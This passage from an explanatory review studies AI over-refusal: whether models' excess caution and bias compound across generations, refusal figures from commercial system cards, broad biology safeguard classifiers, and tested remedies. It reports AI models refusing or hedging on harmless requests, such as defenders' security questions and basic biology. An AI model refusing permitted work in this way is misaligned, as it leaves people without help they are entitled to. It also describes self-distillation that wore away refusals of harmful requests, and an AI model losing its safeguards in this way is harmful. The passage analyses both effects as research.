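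Lost users could affect over-refusal as well. If a chatbot won't tell gardeners how to kill slugs, they may stop asking, and the developer will collect fewer of the harmless but alarming prompts that help correct the problem. Wang and colleagues didn't test anything like this. A loop can also narrow a difference, as it did in their results on mathematics, where the gap in accuracy between easy and hard questions shrank over the rounds.

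Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) compared restarted and continual training in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*. They first trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on 27,752 human-written biographies covering 28 professions. The model then generated replacement biographies, either by continuing the first 30 tokens of a real one or by writing a new one when given three real examples.

To measure gender bias, the team asked each model which of two similar professions, such as nurse and physician, matched a real biography. For each profession, they took the difference between the model's accuracy for men and for women, then averaged the squared differences. The table shows this score after each round, and a higher score means a larger gap. Round 0 is the model trained only on human biographies.

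| Each round starts from | How the model wrote biographies | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous model | Continued a real opening | 13.2 | 15.8 | 15.4 | 15.9 | 20.4 | 19.4 |
| Previous model | Followed three examples | 13.2 | 16.4 | 18.8 | 15.6 | 13.9 | 13.5 |
| Same starting model | Continued a real opening | 13.2 | 17.5 | 17.4 | 14.2 | 18.3 | 17.9 |
| Same starting model | Followed three examples | 13.2 | 16.4 | 16.4 | 18.2 | 19.7 | 18.9 |

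Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias grows in both regimes, but less strongly and less steadily with restarts. The biographies with real openings give this some support, but in the others the gap ended far higher with restarts (18.9) than without them (13.5). The gap without restarts may have ended lower because the model had deteriorated, rather than because it had become fairer. Its MMLU score had fallen from 42.1 to 24.6 per cent, about what guessing would give, and when a model does badly overall, it has less room to do even worse for women.

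The restarted series with real openings is also weaker evidence of compounding than it looks. The gap rose from 13.2 to 17.5 in the first round, then dipped before reaching 17.9 four rounds later, so nearly all of the increase came in the first round. Only the restarted series with three examples looks much like steady growth. Proskurina and colleagues give no margins of error for these scores, so some of the ups and downs may be noise.

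### Refusals that wore away

Refusals declined in the only one of these experiments that tracked them. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) started with two 14-billion-parameter models, Qwen3 and Phi-4, that refused most harmful requests. They trained each model by repeated self-distillation, in which one model serves as both teacher and student. The teacher sees the request with some extra text, and the student learns to give the teacher's reply without seeing that text. The updated student then becomes the teacher for the next round.

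The extra text in these experiments was harmless, and in one variant it came from a simulated user who accepted and even praised the model's refusals. Yet compliance with the harmful requests in SORRY-Bench, a public test set, rose from 31 per cent to as much as 97 per cent for Qwen3 and from 26 to 94 per cent for Phi-4. With the simulated user, Qwen3's compliance reached 64 per cent at most. Abdel Sadek and colleagues report each model's scores from the point in training when they were worst, which was not necessarily the end.

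The shift away from refusing is surprising because the models were learning from their own refusals. In the experiment by López-Ávila and colleagues, a model also trained on refusals it had written, and it began to over-refuse severely. Their method used complete refusals as targets, so every step made refusing more likely. Self-distillation instead trains the student to reproduce the changes that the extra text makes to the teacher's predictions. Even if both versions of the model refuse, those changes can make refusing slightly less likely, and the effect can accumulate over many steps.

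A slight shift towards refusing might accumulate in the same way. As a control, Abdel Sadek and colleagues added text that discouraged the model from helping, and compliance with harmful requests fell or stayed about level. Both of their benchmarks contain only harmful requests, so they don't measure whether the control also made the models refuse harmless ones.

This is a weaker test of inheritance than it sounds, because each "round" was a small training step on one model, and nobody trained a new model on the results. The decline also did not occur when the training prompts were harmless ones chosen at random. But the experiment is a good reason not to assume that a model's caution must grow, or even persist, when it trains on its own outputs.

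### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement comes from how growth is defined. In Holistic AI's experiment, the right-leaning share rose by 13.9 percentage points after the first trained model, just under the 15 that Roe and colleagues require. Wang and colleagues saw a rise of 15.5 points but stopped after three rounds, one short of the minimum. Neither result would count as amplification by that test, although a share of articles and a judge's score aren't really on the same scale. The threshold would also miss a lot of over-refusal. A model whose refusal rate on harmless prompts rose from 2 to 10 per cent would refuse five times as often but still fall 7 points short of the threshold.

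The starting weights explain more. Roe and colleagues had to teach their models to be mystical or superstitious, so each restart returned to weights with little of the trait. GPT-2, by contrast, had a political lean before the loop began, and Qwen2.5-0.5B already treated men's and women's biographies differently. Restarting from such a model brings the bias back every time, and the text from the previous round adds to it. Iterated learning predicts this, since each learner is pulled towards the same prior. Wang and colleagues class the GPT-2 experiment as restarting from the base model, so restarts don't always prevent a bias from growing.

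Over-refusal is more like a taught trait if the developer restarts from a base model, because the base models Yu and colleagues tested refused very few of XSTest's safe prompts. Over-refusal is more like GPT-2's political lean if the developer restarts from a finished chat model that already over-refuses. Hedging is harder to classify because none of these studies measured how much base models hedge.

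The training method affects how much of a model's earlier behaviour persists after further training. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to favour one American party's answers to survey questions, then trained it again on an even mix of both parties' answers. A second round of SFT removed the preference, but DPO on the same mix left it nearly unchanged. A developer who updates a chat model through repeated DPO may therefore need data weighted against over-refusal rather than balanced data.

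Liu and colleagues also measured how much a single training run exaggerates the more common view in its data. They varied the share of answers that matched one group's majority view from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of ten. On the questions covered in training, the trained models gave the more common view more often than it appeared in the data. SFT alone and the sequences ending in DPO produced the most exaggeration, and those ending in GRPO the least. Most of the exaggeration disappeared when the models reasoned before answering.

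If refusals work the same way, repeated SFT could polarise them much as collecting only the most likely replies would. A model could refuse more questions about poisons and fewer about nearly everything else, with little change in its average refusal rate. The experiment trained each model on a fixed mix of survey answers, so it tests only one step of the loop.

How the outputs are chosen also matters. Holistic AI always took the model's most likely continuation, which Taori and Hashimoto had shown can skew a dataset towards whatever is already common. The DPO experiments by Roe and colleagues select more strongly, because they treat the newest model's reply as the preferred one in every comparison. Their imitation experiments did not select among outputs, and the traits mostly stayed level or faded.

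Model size has no consistent effect across these studies. Bias grew in GPT-2 and in a model of half a billion weights, but also in the larger Llama 3.1 8B. Roe and colleagues saw mostly persistence or decay in models from 1 to 70 billion weights. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion weights and found that refusals eroded more in the larger ones.

Human text slowed the growth in some cases, but not reliably. Wang and colleagues found that adding each round's data to the original articles slowed the rise in political slant. In Proskurina and colleagues' experiment, the gender gap grew even when the biographies had real openings and about half their text was human. Training only on human biographies had already raised the gap from 10.3 to 13.2. Human data dilutes a habit only if the habit is rarer in that data than in the model's own outputs. Ordinary human writing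 should therefore dilute over-refusal, but human-written safety examples may not, because training on even correct refusals can lead a model to refuse harmless requests.

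## Refusal rates across successive commercial models

If over-caution compounds in practice, each new model from a developer should refuse more harmless requests than the last one on the same test. The published figures mostly show small changes in both directions. They describe finished products, so they can show whether over-refusal has grown but provide much less evidence about why.

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared how GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 responded to the same sensitive questions in March and June 2023. GPT-4's rate of direct answers fell from 21 to 5 per cent, while GPT-3.5's rose from 2 to 8 per cent. Models aren't supposed to answer these questions directly, so GPT-4's change may have been an improvement. On OR-Bench's harmless prompts, Cui and colleagues found that later versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo over-refused less than earlier ones,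 and that Llama 3 over-refused less than Llama 2.

### Anthropic's releases in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, give a longer series. Each card covers one set of harmless requests on sensitive subjects and one set of requests that break Anthropic's rules. The figures below come from the *System Card Addendum* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.1, the February 2026 card for Opus 4.6, and the *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5. Haiku, Sonnet and Opus are Anthropic's small, medium and large models, and Fable is a more capable line above them.

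| Date and languages of the test | Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests handled safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025, English | Opus 4 | 0.05% | 97.27% |
| August 2025, English | Opus 4.1 | 0.08% | 98.76% |
| February 2026, seven languages | Sonnet 4.5 | 0.09% | 97.95% |
| February 2026, seven languages | Haiku 4.5 | 0.26% | 98.70% |
| February 2026, seven languages | Opus 4.5 | 0.83% | 99.69% |
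| February 2026, seven languages | Opus 4.6 | 0.68% | 99.64% |
| July 2026, seven languages | Opus 4.8 | 0.35% | 97.46% |
| July 2026, seven languages | Fable 5 | 0.01% | 96.94% |
| July 2026, seven languages | Sonnet 5 | 0.59% | 96.65% |
| July 2026, seven languages | Opus 5 | 0.09% | 96.34% |

The listed Opus figures rise from 0.08 to 0.83 per cent and then fall with each subsequent model. Much of the rise comes from changes to the test. When Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it reported an over-refusal rate of 0.23 per cent in the model's card. Less than three months later, the figure for the same model was 0.83 per cent, after Anthropic had added Hindi and a new group of prompts about high-yield explosives to the test. Leaving out Hindi would lower the average only to about 0.72 per cent, so the explosives prompts probably account for most of the difference.

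Refusal rates are safer to compare within a single version of the test. The change from Opus 4 to 4.1 was within the margin of error. From 4.1 to 4.5, the rate rose from 0.13 to 0.23 per cent on the test Anthropic used in November. It then fell between Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and again between 4.8 and 5. The rate rose clearly in only one of these four comparisons, and by a small amount, which doesn't look like compounding.

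Opus 5 refused fewer harmless requests than Opus 4.8, but it also handled slightly fewer harmful ones safely (right-hand column), so it may just refuse less often overall. Anthropic traces most of the model's lower safety score to answers about illegal drugs and disordered eating that gave more practical detail than they should have.

Rates this close to zero are also a poor guide to harder cases. Anthropic calls the standard test nearly saturated, and for the Opus 4.6 card it generated 70,000 new harmless prompts in English, some with elaborate justifications or an academic setting. The order of the models reversed on these prompts. Sonnet 4.5, which had refused the fewest harmless requests on the standard test, refused 8.50 per cent of the new ones, compared with 6.01 per cent for Haiku 4.5, 0.83 per cent for Opus 4.5 and 0.04 per cent for Opus 4.6.

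In one of these prompts, a medical student describes a hospital placement at length and then asks for common symptoms of chemical exposure. Sonnet 4.5 declined, partly because the detail seemed designed to make the request look legitimate. Opus 4.6 answered. It also handled 99.18 per cent of a harder set of harmful requests safely, compared with 98.40 per cent for Sonnet 4.5. The newer model was better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones, though it is also from a larger tier.

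Anthropic decides which requests count as harmless, and some of its choices are debatable. A user writing safety training for cleaners asked at what ratios bleach and ammonia become hazardous when mixed. Opus 4.5 and 4.6 both withheld the ratios, and Anthropic presents the newer model's reply as an improvement because it started by directing the user to official sources. Many people would call both replies over-cautious. If a developer approves of a refusal, it won't count it as a fault, so its benchmark won't show whether such refusals persist in later models.

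### Rises, falls and hedging in newer models

In tests of Claude as a coding agent, Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious cyber requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused harmless ones more often. Extra refusal training would produce this pattern if its effects spread to harmless requests, but Anthropic doesn't say what caused it.

Anthropic (2026) reports that Haiku 5.5 helped with 98.9 per cent of permitted security requests, up from 88.7 per cent for Haiku 4.5, and refused 84.3 per cent of harmful ones, up from 66.6 per cent. On a set of 300 legitimate election questions, Haiku 5.5 refused one (0.33 per cent) and Haiku 4.5 refused none, which is too small a difference to show a rise in refusals.

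Hedging may persist even when refusals become less common. Anthropic ran about 4,100 simulated sessions and used another model to check them for eight kinds of misleading behaviour. Sonnet 5.5 did better than Sonnet 5 on seven of them. On the eighth, giving evasive or overly careful answers about contentious political and social issues, the two were similar, and Sonnet 5.5 was slightly worse than most recent Claude models. In a separate test of political requests, Sonnet 5.5 refused less often than Sonnet 5. This suggests that flat refusals fell while evasive answers didn't, a difference that refusal rates alone wouldn't show, but the evidence is weak because the two tests used different prompts.

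Some users feel that newer models have become more cautious. Android Authority's *I used to love Claude* (2026) reports the most trouble with Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 and Sonnet 4.6, and the least with Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Sonnet 5 refused to help with a story about aliens who cast doubt on religious history, then wrote it when given the same prompts in a new conversation. One person's chats can't establish a trend, but the complaint about Sonnet 5 fits Anthropic's July figures, in which it had the highest over-refusal rate of the five models.

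### Why a rise need not come from earlier models

The system prompt can raise over-refusal without any training. In the July tests, Opus 5 refused 0.09 per cent of harmless requests when developers used it directly, and 0.47 per cent on claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer site, where a system prompt includes safety instructions. For Fable 5, the rates were 0.01 and 0.49 per cent. The settings also differed in other ways, such as Opus 5 always reasoning before it answers on claude.ai, but the weights were the same, so inheritance from earlier models can't explain the gap.

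Over-refusal can also appear and disappear within one model's training. Early versions of Opus 4.6 refused too often, which Anthropic traced to prompts containing images and reduced later in training. If Anthropic hadn't caught the problem, it might have remained in the released model, and outsiders could easily have assumed it was inherited from Opus 4.5.

This also makes the falling rates less reassuring. Anthropic tests for over-refusal during training and corrects what it finds, so the public record contains only corrected models. If data from earlier models raised the refusal rate slightly in every generation, and developers lowered it again before each release, the published rates could look flat. Anthropic's training methods could allow such an increase. The company says it trained Opus 5 partly on synthetic data from other models and filtered its training data with methods that included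 classification, but it doesn't say how much of the data was synthetic or whether anyone checked it for excess caution.

A developer may also choose to be more cautious because a new model is more capable. Claude Fable 5 is the clearest recent case.

### The Claude Fable 5 classifiers

When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it added new safeguard classifiers, separate programs that check requests and can stop the main model from answering. Anthropic said in the launch announcement that it had tuned them to be cautious and that they would sometimes block harmless requests. The classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities by collecting its outputs. When a classifier flagged a request, the older Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user saw a notice. Most biology and chemistry requests went to Opus 4.8. Over 95 per cent of early sessions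 involved no switch, but the share must have been far lower for people working in biology.

A related safeguard, on requests about developing advanced language models, was not visible to users at first. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic apologised, agreed to make it visible, and warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

Anthropic withdrew the model after a US export-control order on 12 June, and access returned around the start of July. Users then posted screenshots of flagged questions, which, according to NDTV Profit (2026), included how a caterpillar turns into a butterfly, a question about mitochondria, and the top ten unanswered questions in cancer research. The mitochondria question still got a basic answer, with a notice that the safeguards were "intentionally broad right now".

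Screenshots can mislead, but Anthropic has confirmed the general pattern. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (7 August 2026) reports that the company intentionally launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. Anthropic's tests suggested that Fable 5 could substantially help someone develop a biological weapon, and harmful biology is often hard to distinguish from useful biology. The blood-pressure drug captopril, for example, came from research on toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic judged that a narrower classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

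It spent several weeks building that narrower classifier:

1. The team rewrote the rules that define which content the classifier should block, describing harmless uses in detail, and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment.
2. It made new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier.
3. It checked that the new version still generally caught harmful and dual-use research, meaning work that could serve either medicine or weapons.

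In Anthropic's tests, this reduced biology-related switches to another model by about 85 per cent. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked, so the company still considered Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research.

Fable 5 itself was hardly over-cautious. It had the lowest over-refusal rate in the July table, 0.01 per cent, because Anthropic ran that test without the production classifiers. A user who asked about mitochondria with the classifiers running would have found the model over-cautious, while a researcher who tested the model alone would not have.

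Outside testers could easily confuse refusals caused by flagged requests with the model's own refusals. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, a flagged request sent through the API, the service that most evaluators used, came back as a refusal unless the tester had set up a fallback. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, Opus 4.8 answered flagged requests, and the only record of the switch was a separate log entry. Refusal rates measured by outside testers would therefore have shown a sharp rise in over-refusal with Fable 5, even though the model's own tendency to refuse had fallen.

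The blocks would affect a later model only if someone trained it on the resulting responses. A company that collected Fable 5's replies through the API could pick up refusals that Fable 5 never wrote, and one that collected them through Claude Code could mistake Opus 4.8's answers for Fable 5's. A developer who used the launch version of the same classifier to filter pre-training text could also remove most of the biology from a successor's training data.

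Anthropic keeps all traffic from Fable 5 for 30 days but says it won't use that data to train new Claude models, which would prevent over-cautious replies in that data from influencing them. It does train some models on user feedback and bug reports, and its help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* asks users to report wrongly blocked requests. The company says these reports help it narrow the safeguards, so they are more likely to reduce over-caution than to pass it on.

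The next release was again less restrictive in cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* claims 60 per cent fewer false positives there, partly because the company now allowed the model to look for software vulnerabilities, so some of the fall came from a rule change rather than a more accurate classifier. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the classifiers still intervened more readily than those on Opus 5, and Anthropic kept a wider safety margin because the model was better at cyberattacks. On this record, caution rose abruptly with a new capability and then eased over about three months, whereas compounding would have made it keep rising.

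### The cost to people defending computer systems

Even a steady level of over-refusal can do harm. *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026) describes a study by the AI company Scale of 2,390 real exchanges from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams protect live systems from professional attackers. All the requests came from defenders, and 12.2 per cent, or about 290, were refused outright. Counting answers too vague to act on would raise the figure.

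The refusal rate varied greatly with the task. It was 43.8 per cent for the students' requests about hardening a system against attack, 34.3 per cent for those about analysing malware, and 18.9 per cent for those about responding to an incident. No requests to analyse logs, which rarely use attack terms, were refused. Across all tasks, refusal was 2.72 times as likely when a request contained words such as "exploit", "payload" or "bypass".

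Attack words are more common in some tasks than in others, so part of that ratio may reflect which tasks the students requested. Still, the kernel account of safety tuning would predict such a ratio, because a defender's question about an exploit looks very similar to an attacker's. The pattern also resembles the reaction to alarming words that XSTest was designed to find.

Explaining the situation made refusals more likely. When the Scale team removed statements such as "I'm on the blue team" (the defending side) from requests that had been refused, the refusal rate dropped from 21.8 to 13.7 per cent. Sonnet 4.5 similarly treated the medical student's detailed explanation as grounds for suspicion. Opus 4.6 almost never did so on Anthropic's test, so this behaviour does not have to persist in later models. It is unclear whether the improvement extends to cybersecurity, because the two tests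 used very different requests.

Campbell argues that such refusals slow the response to real attacks, while attackers face no equivalent limits. The study counted refusals but did not measure delays. It also included no requests from attackers, so it can't show how much more help they would get from a model that refused less. The results are evidence of a current problem, but they cover one body of requests and don't follow successive models, so they can't show a trend.

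### Persistence without inherited data

A behaviour can also last because people keep choosing it. In its essay on stickiness, Forethought calls the transfer of behaviour through training data "direct inertia" and identifies three other kinds of inertia.

Institutional inertia comes from inside the company. A model specification, the document that sets out how a model should behave, usually reflects agreement among lawyers, researchers, managers and outside advisers, so reopening it takes time. The company may have built its training process around the document, and its staff may be proud of it. They also know how the current rules work across billions of conversations, whereas new rules could fail in unfamiliar ways. Forethought therefore expects companies to make small adjustments and rarely start over.

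Users' habits and developers' software both make a model's refusal behavior harder to change. People get used to what a model will and won't do, so a company may seem overbearing if its next model refuses more, or irresponsible if it refuses less. Other businesses build products that rely on the model to refuse blatantly harmful requests, and they might have to add their own filters if a new model stopped doing so.

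The remaining kind Forethought describes is norm-setting inertia. When the public knows how models behave and approves, visibly changing that behaviour is politically or commercially damaging. The essay's main example is impartiality towards governments and companies. By the essay's reasoning, this inertia should protect popular behaviour most. It would protect refusals to help with weapons, but would hardly protect refusals to explain mitochondria. Warnings on medical answers could fall somewhere in between.

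Forethought gives arguments for these forces but no measurements of how strong each one is. Still, the forces explain some things in Anthropic's record better than the data loop does. Anthropic designed the classifiers on Opus 5 to block the same kinds of exchange as those on Fable 5, apart from the search for vulnerabilities in source code, and it released Fable 5.1 with Fable 5's biological safeguards. These restrictions passed from one product to the next because Anthropic decided to keep them, which would have happened even if no model had trained on another's text.

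Training on earlier models' outputs explains habits that nobody chose better than it explains deliberate refusal policies. Vicuna picked up "As an AI language model" from ChatGPT conversations, although its developers did not share OpenAI's rules, staff or customers. Mentions of goblins spread through several OpenAI models, though no policy encouraged them. Stock apologies and needless warnings probably spread the same way. Policies on which subjects to refuse more likely persist because developers choose to keep them.

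Neither kind of persistence looks very strong for flat refusals of harmless requests. Anthropic cut most of the unwanted biology blocks within two months of launching Fable 5. The refusal rate for prompts with long justifications was 8.50 per cent for Sonnet 4.5 but almost zero for Opus 4.6, released less than five months later. This supports Forethought's view that developers can fairly easily undo behaviour that is well defined and easy to notice. The Fable 5 blocks were an especially easy case because Anthropic had said from the start that it meant to narrow them and its customers were complaining.

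Forethought's three additional forces would tend to keep caution at its current level, so they would also resist an increase. They could make caution grow only if restrictions were easier to add than to remove, so that each release kept the old restrictions and added more. Forethought expects resistance in both directions, and Anthropic has recently both added and removed restrictions.

To test whether text from earlier models contributes to over-refusal, a developer could train two new models under the same specification and with the same human-written safety examples, but include the earlier models' text in only one model's training data. If both over-refused equally, the specification and examples would be enough to explain the over-refusal. If the model trained on the earlier text over-refused more, the difference would be due to that text.

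## Interventions that have been tested

Researchers have found several ways to reduce over-refusal in a single model. Others have tried to stop traits such as gender bias from growing when models train on earlier models' outputs. The two lines of work hardly overlap, so there is little direct evidence on whether a fix for over-refusal would last beyond the first model it is applied to.

### Training on harmless prompts that look harmful

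The most direct remedy is to add harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, with helpful answers, to the training data. For *FalseReject*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) built about 15,000 such training examples and a separate test set of 1,100 prompts. Llama 3.1 405B listed the people, places, objects and ideas in known harmful prompts. Another model used these lists to write prompts that sound dangerous but aren't, while a critic model tried to tell whether each one was really harmful. The team kept a prompt only if at least one of several chat models refused it and it was found harmless in a final check.

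Researchers fine-tuned base models on 12,000 general examples, with or without about 1,300 examples from the FalseReject dataset. Adding the FalseReject examples raised the share of OR-Bench's hard prompts that Llama 3 8B answered at least in part from 45 to 65 per cent. On FalseReject's own test set, the share rose from 57 to 99 per cent, but OR-Bench is the fairer test because FalseReject's test prompts were produced by the same process as its training examples.

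Some of the improvement may have come from replacing refusals with hedging. Each training reply sets out the safe and unsafe readings of a request, answers the safe one, raises concerns about the other and ends with a reminder to be careful. A model that learned this style might tell a gardener how to kill slugs but add a paragraph on the misuse of poisons. The scoring counts such replies as successes, and a student model trained on them could learn to add similar warnings.

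Training on the careful answers in FalseReject also made Llama 3 8B safer when handling harmful requests. When trained only on general reasoning examples, the model responded safely to 17 per cent of the harmful requests in AdvBench. Adding the FalseReject examples raised this to 100 per cent, even though their prompts were all meant to be harmless. The model seems to have learned caution from the answers and applied it to other prompts, which suggests that hedged answers can spread caution much as refusals do.

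In *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small reasoning model derived from DeepSeek R1 on 1,000 safe replies to harmful prompts. The model then refused up to 54.7 per cent of 150 safe prompts from XSTest. When they added the other 100 safe XSTest prompts to the training data, with answers from R1, it refused between 6.7 and 12 per cent, depending on the style of reasoning in the safety examples.

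By contrast, Lu and colleagues added all 250 of XSTest's safe prompts and saw little improvement, probably because their data already included 20,000 ordinary instructions and the look-alikes made up about 1 per cent of the mix. In the other experiment, the 100 harmless prompts were 9 per cent of the data and the only examples of when to answer. Its large improvement is therefore better evidence against training on refusals alone than for adding 100 look-alikes to an ordinary mix.

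### Separating the prompts before safety tuning

Lu and colleagues had more success with contrastive refinement, a training stage added before safety tuning. It aims to reduce the similarity between harmless and harmful prompts in the model's internal activations that lets refusals spread. The stage uses 250 harmless XSTest prompts and 500 harmful prompts. At a layer near the middle of the network, it pulls together the activations for prompts of the same kind and pushes apart those for different kinds. It pushes hardest on the pairs the model separates least well, and the later layers stay frozen.

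Under some simplifying assumptions, Lu and colleagues prove that the kernel, which measures how strongly training on one prompt affects another, can't exceed a limit set by those activations:

$$\|K(x', x)\| \le c\, h(x')^{\top} Q\, h(x) + \Delta$$

Here h(x) is the model's activations at the chosen layer after prompt x, Q is a matrix that weights them, c is a constant and Δ is a small remainder. Separating the activations for harmful and harmless prompts lowers the limit, so learning to refuse a harmful prompt has less effect on how the model responds to a harmless prompt that resembles it.

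After the extra stage, the models went through ordinary safety tuning with 1,000 refusals. Qwen2.5-7B then complied with 71 per cent of OR-Bench prompts, compared with 34 per cent without the stage. For Llama 3 8B, the figure rose from 59 to 85 per cent. Compliance on XSTest rose too, but the models had been trained on those same prompts.

General ability fell somewhat. Llama 3 8B's score on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, fell from 45 to 39 per cent. GPT-4o-mini chose this model's everyday replies over those of the model tuned in the standard way 46 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would be a tie.

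The fix changes the model's weights rather than a dataset. Lu and colleagues trace the similarity between the prompts to pre-training, so a developer who pre-trains a new base model would probably have to apply the fix again.

### Giving reasons before a refusal, or instead of one

In *Think Before Refusal*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) first prompted finished chat models to explain each request before answering it. Llama 2 7B's compliance with XSTest's safe prompts rose from 84 to 94 per cent, and its compliance with unsafe ones only from 0 to 1 per cent.

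The team then built the explanation into training. They fine-tuned 15 base models, with 2 to 70 billion weights, on 1,800 ordinary instructions and 200 harmful ones. One version of the training data paired each harmful prompt with a standard refusal, and the other added a short explanation of the request before the refusal. After training with explanations written by GPT-4, Llama 2 70B complied with 96 per cent of XSTest's safe prompts, compared with 64 per cent after standard training. Explanations that the base models wrote themselves also helped, but less.

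*Refuse without Refusal* describes dropping the refusal altogether and training only on the reason. Suppose the training prompt asks for ways to make counterfeit money. The replies would look roughly like this:

| Method | Training reply |
|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal | I'm sorry, but I can't help with that. |
| Explanation, then refusal | This request asks for ways to make counterfeit money, which is a crime. I'm sorry, but I can't help with that. |
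| Reason only | Counterfeiting money is illegal and can lead to heavy penalties and a ruined reputation. |

The last reply never states a refusal, but it gives the would-be forger nothing useful.

The experiment used 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 safety examples. When the safety replies opened with a refusal and then gave the reason, Llama 3.1 8B complied with 39 per cent of XSTest's safe prompts. When they gave only the reason, it complied with 71 per cent. Reasons that named the requested act, such as counterfeiting, raised this to 80 per cent, while vaguer ones about "this kind of behavior" gave 66 per cent. The grader counted partial refusals and over-careful replies as failures, so the improvement is unlikely to come from hedged answers replacing refusals.

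The two studies agree that a reply's opening words matter. Si and colleagues put the refusal at the end of the reply instead of the start, which raised compliance from 39 to 60 per cent. This fits the earlier finding that a reply's first token largely determines whether the model refuses. If the training replies to harmful prompts all begin with "I'm sorry", a small increase in the probability of that opening is enough to make the model refuse a harmless prompt that resembles a harmful one.

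A developer who adds safety examples with explanations to an old dataset without them could end up with a model that hedges. Si and colleagues asked versions of Llama 2 7B how to kill a Python process. The version trained without explanations refused, and the one trained with an explanation in every safety example described the right command. The version trained with explanations in only half of its safety examples advised against killing the process and suggested restarting the computer. This evidence comes from one prompt.

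### Grading the reply

Developers can also discourage over-refusal during reinforcement learning by changing which responses earn a high score. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) blamed some over-caution on unclear instructions to human graders. In one of their experiments at OpenAI, where graders compared replies to messages about self-harm, some favoured replies that gave a US hotline number, which doesn't help people elsewhere.

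The team replaced these human judgements with yes-or-no statements about a reply, such as whether it refuses, apologises or criticises the user. A language model estimates the probability φᵢ that each statement is true, and the total reward for a reply is

$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{helpful}} + \sum_i w_i \phi_i$$

R_helpful is the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness, and each weight wᵢ sets how much a statement adds or subtracts.

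Suppose the reward model gives 0.5 to a polite refusal of the gardener's question and 0.4 to a good answer. If the rules subtract 0.5 for refusing and add 0.5 for answering, the refusal totals 0 and the answer 0.9. The rules can therefore correct a reward model that scores refusals above good answers, and Mu and colleagues report that they did so in practice.

The models were compared on an F1 score, which combines safety and usefulness and is low if either is low. The rule-based model scored 97.1, a model trained only to be helpful scored 95.8, and one trained on human safety judgements scored 91.7. Training on the human judgements therefore lowered the score, presumably because it made the model refuse too much.

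The method still depends on the grader, whose accuracy on hand-labelled replies ranged from 44 per cent for the smallest model to 94 per cent for the largest. Mu and colleagues chose a grader without safety tuning because it was more precise at labelling disallowed content. Which replies the rules favour also depends on how the request is classified under the written policy. If a harmless prompt is misclassified as forbidden, the rules reward refusing it.

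OpenAI's next method puts more weight on what the reply contains. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe how the company trained GPT-5 to give as much help as its safety policy allows. One judge scores a reply's safety, s, and another its helpfulness, h, both from 0 to 1. The reward is their product:

$$r = h \times s$$

A refusal can score fairly well for helpfulness if it includes a reason and a safe alternative. But when a full answer is safe, it should score higher than either a refusal or a vague reply.

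That holds only if the safety judge isn't over-cautious. Suppose a full answer about slugs scores 0.9 for helpfulness and a vague one 0.6. If both get full marks for safety, the full answer earns the higher reward. If the judge gives the full answer only 0.6 for safety because it mentions poison, its reward falls to 0.54 and the vague answer wins. In general, the full answer earns more only when

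$$\frac{s_{\text{full}}}{s_{\text{vague}}} > \frac{h_{\text{vague}}}{h_{\text{full}}}$$

In this example, the judge must give the full answer at least two-thirds of the vague answer's safety score. An earlier model that favors caution could therefore still train its successor to hedge.

To test safe completions, the OpenAI team trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. The team compared four replies from each version to about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The version trained with safe completions was substantially more helpful. It was also safer on "dual-use" prompts, whose answers could serve good or bad purposes, and about as safe on the rest. The team measured how helpful the safe replies were rather than how often each version refused harmless prompts, so this is only an indirect test of over-refusal.

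A refusal rate might miss the effect, as responses to one prompt show. When asked for the current, battery and wiring needed to set off fireworks material from a distance, OpenAI's o3, which was trained to either comply or refuse, gave full details. It refused a slightly more suspicious wording of the same request. GPT-5 withheld the details even for the first wording and offered to help with safety standards and a generic circuit diagram. That is more consistent and probably safer, but a licensed fireworks technician might call it over-cautious.

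### Whether the fixes make models less safe

One objection is that a model that refuses fewer harmless requests will also refuse fewer harmful ones, and comparisons between models give this some support. Yuan, Nie and colleagues found that DeepSeek R1, which had the lowest refusal rate on their safe prompts, refused 81 per cent of the unsafe ones. Qwen2-VL refused 91 per cent of the unsafe prompts, but also far more of the safe ones.

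Tests of the remedies themselves are more encouraging. The table shows how often models gave unsafe replies to harmful requests, without and with each remedy. The tests and graders differ between rows, so figures are comparable only within a row.

| Change | Model | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| FalseReject examples | Llama 3 8B | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| FalseReject examples | Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2% | 5.3% |
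| 100 harmless prompts | Model derived from R1 | 1.3–2.0% | 4.0–7.3% |
| Contrastive refinement | Llama 3 8B | 7% | 9% |
| Contrastive refinement | Qwen2.5-7B | 5% | 6% |
| Explanation before refusal | Llama 2 70B | 1% | 1% |
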